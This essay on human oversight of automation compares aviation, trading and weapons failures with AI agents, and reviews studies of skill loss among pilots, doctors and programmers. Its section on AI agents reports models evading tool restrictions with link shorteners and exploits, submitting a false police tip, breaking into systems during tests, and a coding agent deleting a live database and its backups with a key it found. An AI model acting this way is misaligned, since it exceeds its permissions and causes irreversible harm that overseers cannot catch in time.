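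After the Lion Air crash, Boeing advised pilots to use the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressing on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

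None of these pilots was complacent. They were flying by hand, knew that something was badly wrong and fought it until the end.

More skill might have helped, as the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight showed. In comments on the Ethiopian investigation, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including by managing their speed. But if a design requires an unusually good response to a single faulty sensor, some crew will eventually respond less well. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so pilots no longer have to counter it repeatedly.

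### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, watched losses build up without knowing where they came from.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US financial markets regulator, traces the failure to old code. Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. In an obsolete version, a counter stopped the software once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using that version in 2003 and moved the counter elsewhere in 2005, but left the old code on its servers. In July 2012 it began installing new code that reused the old code's activation signal. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

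When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server ran the old code without its counter and kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

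Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but it was in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was responsible. The monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or issue automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight stayed connected to the market while the technology staff tried to find the fault. At one point the technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old code began trading from those servers too.

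That account had a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions built up at an even rate, they passed the limit in about one second. No person could have enforced it in time. Software could have, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop new orders. The SEC also found no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally.

A more alert person could have helped before trading began. From about 8:01 am, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the opening, skill at finding faults mattered less than the authority to disconnect the trading software before investigating. Someone who had disconnected it after five minutes might have avoided most of the loss.

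The SEC treated the event as a failure of controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under a rule requiring brokers to limit the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013).

### The Patriot missile shootings

Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting its software. Soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003 risked more by hesitating, because a real missile might kill them.

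On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was apparently not working. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, the soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to respond quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

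The British report concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Better training might therefore have saved the aircraft, though that is easier to judge once the aircraft's identity is known. The soldiers had a minute, which was enough time to refuse to fire but hardly enough to identify the aircraft when their main evidence came from the system that had misidentified it.

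A 2005 review by the US Defense Science Board criticised how automatically the system operated and called for more oversight and control by its operators. That would help only if the operators also had independent information, because a person who can see only the machine's classification has little basis for overruling it.

### AI agents whose actions nobody saw

In each of these cases, people knew that something was happening. But an AI agent, which carries out a multi-step task by taking actions such as running commands, may finish doing harm before anyone looks at its work.

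Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its Claude AI models should not have taken. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

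An automated action can go unnoticed for weeks. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had given a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

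The tip did little damage because the website had automatically marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If it had reached a detective, 81 days would have been long enough for the police to waste work on the case or trouble the victim's family. A person who read the form before the agent submitted it could easily have stopped it, but nobody was in a position to.

Anthropic says the cases it has found in these categories had minimal real-world impact. That judgement covers only known cases, and cases are hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines more serious events, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it did not include a set of transcripts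 that was discovered only in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The wider search found no other incidents as serious. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each, so a company cannot rely on staff to read everything its agents do.

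People may also notice an agent's action almost at once but still be too late to stop it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, wiped a company's live database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' site, identifies the company as PocketOS. According to the post, the agent came across an access key in the code during a routine task, used it to reach and delete the database, and then deleted the backups.

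These accounts provide much less evidence than an official investigation would, but the main lesson does not depend on the details. A programmer watching the screen would have had nine seconds to recognise the command, realise that it applied to live data and stop it. Once the database was gone, alertness or skill could help only with the recovery. People had better chances to prevent the deletion earlier, by keeping the key out of the agent's reach or storing a backup that the same key could not delete.

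A slower deletion would give a person more time to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the files disappeared at a steady rate, stopping the agent after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000 of them, but someone who was away for the full 103 seconds would have returned too late to save any.

### What decides whether a person can limit the harm

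The cases differ in how fast the harm builds up, how soon anyone can see it, whether people can undo it and whether they have a stop control that works. When harm builds up at a steady rate, a rough way to combine these is

lasting harm = speed of harm × (time to notice + time to stop) − harm that people can undo.

The time to stop includes any time spent working out what is wrong before using the control.

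| Case | Time in which a person could have acted | Could people undo the harm? | Could people stop the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | Over 3 minutes | Yes, until the aircraft was out of control | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | Several minutes | Yes, but MCAS repeated it | Yes, with switches whose relevance was unclear |
| Knight Capital | Nearly 90 minutes before trading, then 45 minutes of growing losses | Only by selling or buying back shares at a loss | Only by disconnecting it; there was no automatic halt or set procedure |
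| Tornado shooting | About 1 minute | No | Yes, by not firing |
| False police tip | Before submission | Yes, by discarding the tip | Nobody was watching |
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds once deletion began | Not from the deleted backups | Probably not in time |

Greater alertness helps most when a problem develops slowly and leaves visible signs, as on the China Airlines flight and in the hours before Knight's losses. It hardly helps once a nine-second deletion has begun. Skill matters more when people have noticed the problem but do not know how to stop it, as on the Lion Air flight.

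A stop control is useful only if people know when to use it and can accept the consequences. The cut-out switches worked on one Lion Air flight, but the next crew did not connect them with the problem. On the Ethiopian flight, using them left the pilots with a stabiliser they could not move. Knight's staff could have disconnected their system without understanding the fault, whereas the Patriot soldiers risked their lives if they wrongly held fire.

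Making harm reversible can compensate for slow human reactions. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup that the agent couldn't access, the company could have restored most of its data even if nobody had noticed the deletion for hours. Nobody can undo a plane crash, so aviation software must act slowly and visibly enough for an ordinary crew to respond.

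## Do pilots lose the skills that automation has taken over?

How well an ordinary crew can respond depends partly on how much flying its pilots still do themselves. Bainbridge predicted that experienced operators who only monitor a process would gradually become inexperienced. Airline pilots are a good group for testing this because they all learned to fly by hand to a known standard, they now leave most of each flight to the autopilot, and researchers can use a simulator to measure how well they fly without it.

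### How quickly do skills fade?

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies in which 8,719 people learned a task, stopped practising it and later took another test. They measured the loss of skill in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation means that the average person does worse than about 84 per cent of people did straight after training.

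| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Longer gaps in practice tended to go with larger losses of skill. The pattern is uneven, probably because each row covers a different mix of tasks, since skills don't improve between the second week and the third month without practice. Only three results come from gaps of more than a year, and 88 per cent of the data come from laboratories.

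A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has much more data on long gaps without practice. It covers 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement, and estimates that people lose about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy a month, or roughly one standard deviation a year. They lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, also draws on 457 sources. Tatel points out that earlier reviews relied mainly on gaps of days or weeks and included tasks that depended on factual knowledge.

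Some skills fade faster than others. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical tasks, such as those needing coordination. These averages combine results from retests after different lengths of time, so part of the difference could arise because researchers waited longer before retesting some kinds of task.

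Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found a similar difference when they trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of which step they were on.

Airline pilots should be better protected than the people in these studies, because they have practised for thousands of hours and automation reduces their practice without ending it.

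### What 16 Boeing 747 pilots could still do

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised flying with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

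The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand, compared with 1 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble when climbing away from an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown versions of this task, they missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32.

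The pilots did worse when they had to navigate using radio beacons and paper charts.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |

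Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all remembered how to work the equipment. Their mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next, tasks the computer normally does for them. Four pilots failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud.

Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the alerts that would have helped pilots identify an airspeed fault, then made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. All 16 pilots said something was wrong and 15 worked out what it was, but 15 still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

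Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they mentally follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they switch it on and think about something else. But the researchers measured wandering thoughts only on the day of the test, so they could not tell how closely these pilots had followed the automation over the years. The correlations may only show that easily distracted pilots do worse.

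The experiment also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation, so it shows that the pilots were weak at certain tasks, but not how much better they had once been. Navigating from a chart may just be harder than holding an altitude.

### Does recent practice make pilots more accurate?

Comparing pilots who land often with pilots who seldom do is one way to look for an effect of practice. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots from a European airline fly a simulated approach to Munich in which the autopilot failed. The airline chose nearly all of them at random, so the sample was not limited to confident volunteers.

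The pilots had to follow a radio beam down to the runway, staying within one "dot" of it on their display to meet the licensing standard. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains (26 per cent) strayed further than that, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers (7 per cent). The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. They were also 20 years older on average, so age could explain the result.

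A larger study from the same research group, *Flying the Needles* (2016), addressed this problem by testing 126 pilots in four groups. The figures below come from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), which reanalysed the same flights.

| Group | Average age | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
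| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul predicted their accuracy better than anything else. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the hardest part of the approach, long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the beam as short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

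However, the two groups flew different aircraft. The long-haul Airbus A340 is several times heavier than the short-haul A320 and lands faster. Airbus designed them to handle alike, but the researchers accept that pilots cannot fly them exactly the same way.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided this difficulty by testing 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one British low-fares airline. Just after passing their annual check in a simulator, the pilots used the same simulator to fly an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then had to abandon the landing. An examiner judged that 78 per cent flew to a desirable standard and the other 22 per cent to a tolerable but noticeably weaker one.

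In Ebbatson's study, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44), whereas total flying hours made no significant difference. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so a few links would have appeared by chance, but 12 of them were related to recent hand flying. The link with airspeed matters because poor speed control contributes to many accidents involving manual flying.

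The causation may also run the other way, since pilots often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more. A correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80 per cent of the variation between pilots unexplained.

These studies support the claim that pilots fly less accurately when they have had little recent practice, but they are weaker evidence that automation is to blame. *Flying the Needles* claims in its subtitle that automation erodes flying skills, but the short-haul and long-haul pilots it compared all flew highly automated aircraft. The long-haul pilots got less practice largely because longer flights mean fewer landings. An older experiment by Veillette (1995), which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, tested the effect of automation more directly. Pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path than pilots of conventional aircraft.

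An experiment that randomly assigned pilots to fly more or fewer approaches by hand for several months would be much better evidence of cause.

Pilots' opinions of their own skills may be unreliable. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 per cent thought automation had made their manual flying worse. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone and performed below the US standard for an airline pilot's licence. But according to Haslbeck and colleagues, those pilots had overrated their flying.

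### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes what happened next.

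| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up; two brief stall warnings follow |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 s | Near 37,500 feet, a continuous stall warning begins; the co-pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 1 min 5 s | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and starts to fall |
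| About 1 min 40 s | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed and killed all 228 people aboard, the co-pilot mostly raised it. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned it.

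The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute of the original fault. The co-pilot only needed to keep the nose and thrust roughly where they were to stay close to the same altitude. The BEA examined 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s had lost their speed readings in cruise, and none of those crews lost control.

Poor handling started the accident. The co-pilot who was flying made large, abrupt stick movements and spent much of the first half-minute trying to stop the aircraft rolling from side to side while it climbed. After that, the crew's main failure was that they didn't understand what was happening. Neither co-pilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and neither they nor the captain recognised the stall.

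The BEA attributes much of this to surprise, which disrupted the co-pilots' teamwork, and to the cockpit's design. No display clearly showed that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. The flight director repeatedly disappeared and reappeared, and at times its commands could have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the problem even though it was the right action.

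The accident is a common example of deskilling. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* calls skill degradation a key factor in it, citing the BEA's finding that the pilots had no training in manual handling at high altitude. That finding fits never-skilling better, because the co-pilots had had little chance to acquire the skill in the first place. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot at such heights, where the air is thin and the aircraft respond differently to the controls. Extra hand-flown landings would have kept the co-pilots in practice, but would not have taught them to handle an A330 at 35,000 feet.

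The 747 pilots in Casner's simulator faced a similar failure and also came close to stalling, but most lowered the nose as soon as the warning went off. The comparison is imperfect because their warning shook the control column, whereas the A330 gave a spoken warning and a sound, and because they knew they were in an experiment.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying had almost 10,000 hours of experience but was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him.

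According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot selected an autopilot mode that unexpectedly began a climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed, but he thought it still did. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the crew did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet.

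A pilot flying by hand and watching the speed would have noticed it falling, whatever he believed about the throttle. The NTSB blamed the crew's poor control of the descent and monitoring of airspeed, but also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained the automation well enough. Fatigue probably contributed too. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB recommended that it let them fly by hand more often.

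### Why flying became safer anyway

Airline crashes have become rarer as automation has spread, though one might expect more of them if automation weakens pilots' skills. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed in an airline accident or attack fell about 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airbus's accident statistics also show lower fatal accident rates for each newer, more automated generation of airliner.

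Automation cannot take all the credit, since engines, weather forecasting, simulators and warnings about nearby terrain and aircraft also improved. But the figures rule out the idea that deskilling has made flying more dangerous overall. Both trends are possible because

accidents from failed takeovers = number of times pilots must take over × chance that they fail.

Suppose better automation makes emergencies that need manual flying a tenth as common, but lack of practice doubles the chance that a crew mishandles one. Accidents caused by mishandling these emergencies would still fall by 80 per cent. They would have fallen by 90 per cent if pilots had kept their skills, so deskilling would have doubled the number that remained.

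Poor manual flying can feature in a growing share of accidents while flying becomes safer. Imagine 100 accidents in a given number of flights, five of which involve a failed takeover. If automation and other improvements prevent 90 of the other 95, ten accidents remain. Half of those involve a failed takeover, although pilots are no worse at taking over than before. The share of accidents that investigators blame on manual flying therefore doesn't measure deskilling.

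### What regulators have asked airlines to do

By 2011, US officials were openly worried about pilots' skills. An Associated Press report, *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (Lowy, 2011), described a draft study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In more than 60 per cent of the accidents the study examined, pilots had trouble flying manually or made mistakes with the automated controls. The figure combines both problems, and more hand flying would help mainly with the first.

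In January 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions were suitable. Later that year, a working group of regulators, manufacturers and airlines reported weaknesses in pilots' manual skills, including recovering from stalls and taking over from automation. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, also recommends regular practice, warning that constant use of automation "does not strengthen pilots' knowledge and skills in manual flight operation".

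Since 2019, the FAA has also required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall. This training is a more direct response to Air France 447 than general advice to fly by hand, because it teaches pilots to deal with situations they would almost never meet on a normal flight.

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, which made it hard to know whether they were following the advice to do so. The FAA's 2022 guidance, *Flightpath Management*, recommends that airlines train pilots in manual flying and give them opportunities to practise it in normal service.

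Pilots' skills depend on how they practise as well as how often. Casner and colleagues found that 11 of their 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on. A pilot who does this moves the controls but follows the computer's instructions, so this kind of practice probably does little to maintain instrument scanning. It also doesn't exercise navigation or fault diagnosis, the skills that had faded most.

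Practising without the flight director on a passenger flight also carries risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly by hand into East Midlands airport because the weather was fairly good. They had not set the flight director correctly, so they switched it off and continued on basic instruments. The pilot let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators found no earlier fault with the aircraft and concluded that the pilot's manual flying was inadequate.

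## Do doctors, programmers and students lose skill when AI does the work?

Researchers have studied pilots' skills for decades, but most of the evidence about AI dates from 2024 or later. It is also easy to misread, because poor results without an AI tool can come from deskilling, from never-skilling or from a temporary drop in attention among people used to the tool's help.

### How to tell these problems apart

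To show deskilling, researchers have to test people unaided before they start using a tool and again afterwards. Beginners have no earlier skill to lose, so researchers can show never-skilling only by comparing learners who practised with AI against learners who practised without it.

On the first day without the tool, a temporary drop in performance looks the same as deskilling. A doctor who has stopped searching the screen carefully may be back to normal after a few procedures, but one who no longer recognises an abnormal growth will need retraining. To tell which has happened, researchers have to keep testing people for some time after removing the tool.

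One of the clearest reports of deskilling involves non-AI software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, *Nature*, 2026; republished in *Scientific American* in July) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Many health workers fear that AI will affect them in the same way. In a survey that Lenharo cites, 77 per cent of US physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Measuring their actual skill would require testing them without the AI.

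### Colonoscopies in four Polish clinics

The best-known test of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI tools can mark possible growths on the live video to help doctors find them.

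*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed such a tool in late 2021. As part of a trial, the tool then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

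| | Before installation, no AI | After installation, AI off | After installation, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were similar in both periods, doctors found no adenomas in about 6 of every 100 patients where they would previously have found at least one. The rate fell at all four clinics.

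But the patients in the second period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones. Age alone could hardly explain the result, though, because the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by nearly 30 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. After adjusting for age, sex and symptoms, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower in the second period.

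A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways that the records do not show, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each one spent inspecting the bowel.

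The results with the AI on also raise doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the rate with AI should have been about 36 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on, or something unrelated to AI had lowered detection on all days. The study had no comparison group of clinics without the tool, which would have helped to settle this.

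The measured decline was mainly in less dangerous growths. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), though these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

If AI did cause the decline, reduced attention is a more likely reason than lost skill. The doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping.

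In a letter to the journal, a group of doctors (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) called this "skill reallocation" rather than deskilling. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning the image and more on making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. This could be a sensible division of labour while the AI is on, but it would not help patients when it is off. In a reply printed with the letter, three members of the Polish study team described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

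### What later colonoscopy studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial covering 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across. Doctors counted as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial began.

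| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, and about as many doctors had improved as had got worse. Based on the confidence intervals, a lasting decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely in either group, but a smaller one is possible.

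The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. Their last phase came more than a year after their first, on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase. The trial also did not count the smallest growths, where a decline might be easiest to see.

The Polish and Norwegian findings could both be right. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A drop in unaided performance that disappears once doctors stop using AI would fit both results, but it would not be deskilling in the strict sense.

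The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the tool too little for it to affect them, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such tools. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the tool. The doctors with the most skill to lose may therefore be the least likely to rely on these tools.

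A longer study in Japan also found no decline in detection without AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the rest stayed about the same. Like the Polish doctors, they kept using AI throughout, so Pedersen's explanation cannot account for the difference between Poland and Japan. But doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

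A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests from the Japanese data that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. Distraction could cause this while the tool is on even if the doctors' skill is intact. However, doctors do not often overlook an invasive cancer because of a distracting marker. The study also did not randomise patients, so those examined without AI may have had more serious disease.

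Even if doctors do lose unaided skill, that loss has to be weighed against how much AI helps while they are using it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, comparing 42 veterans' health facilities that had AI with 97 that did not. AI raised detection among doctors at every skill level. Patients may therefore be better off overall as long as the AI is available and working.

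### Programmers learning something new

All the Polish doctors were already experts, so that study could not show whether AI stops people from becoming experts. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this by having 52 programmers use Trio, a library (ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to have an AI assistant, which could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. The AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The standardised difference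 means that the average person without AI did better than about 77 per cent of those with it.

In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although all of them completed both tasks and four people in the other group did not. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users finished significantly faster, partly because those without AI got stuck on basic Python unrelated to Trio. The researchers added hints about this for the main trial. AI may therefore save more time on work that requires knowledge a programmer is not trying to learn.

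The two groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how the library behaves. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result.

How people used the AI seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

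| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
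| Relied on it to check code and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

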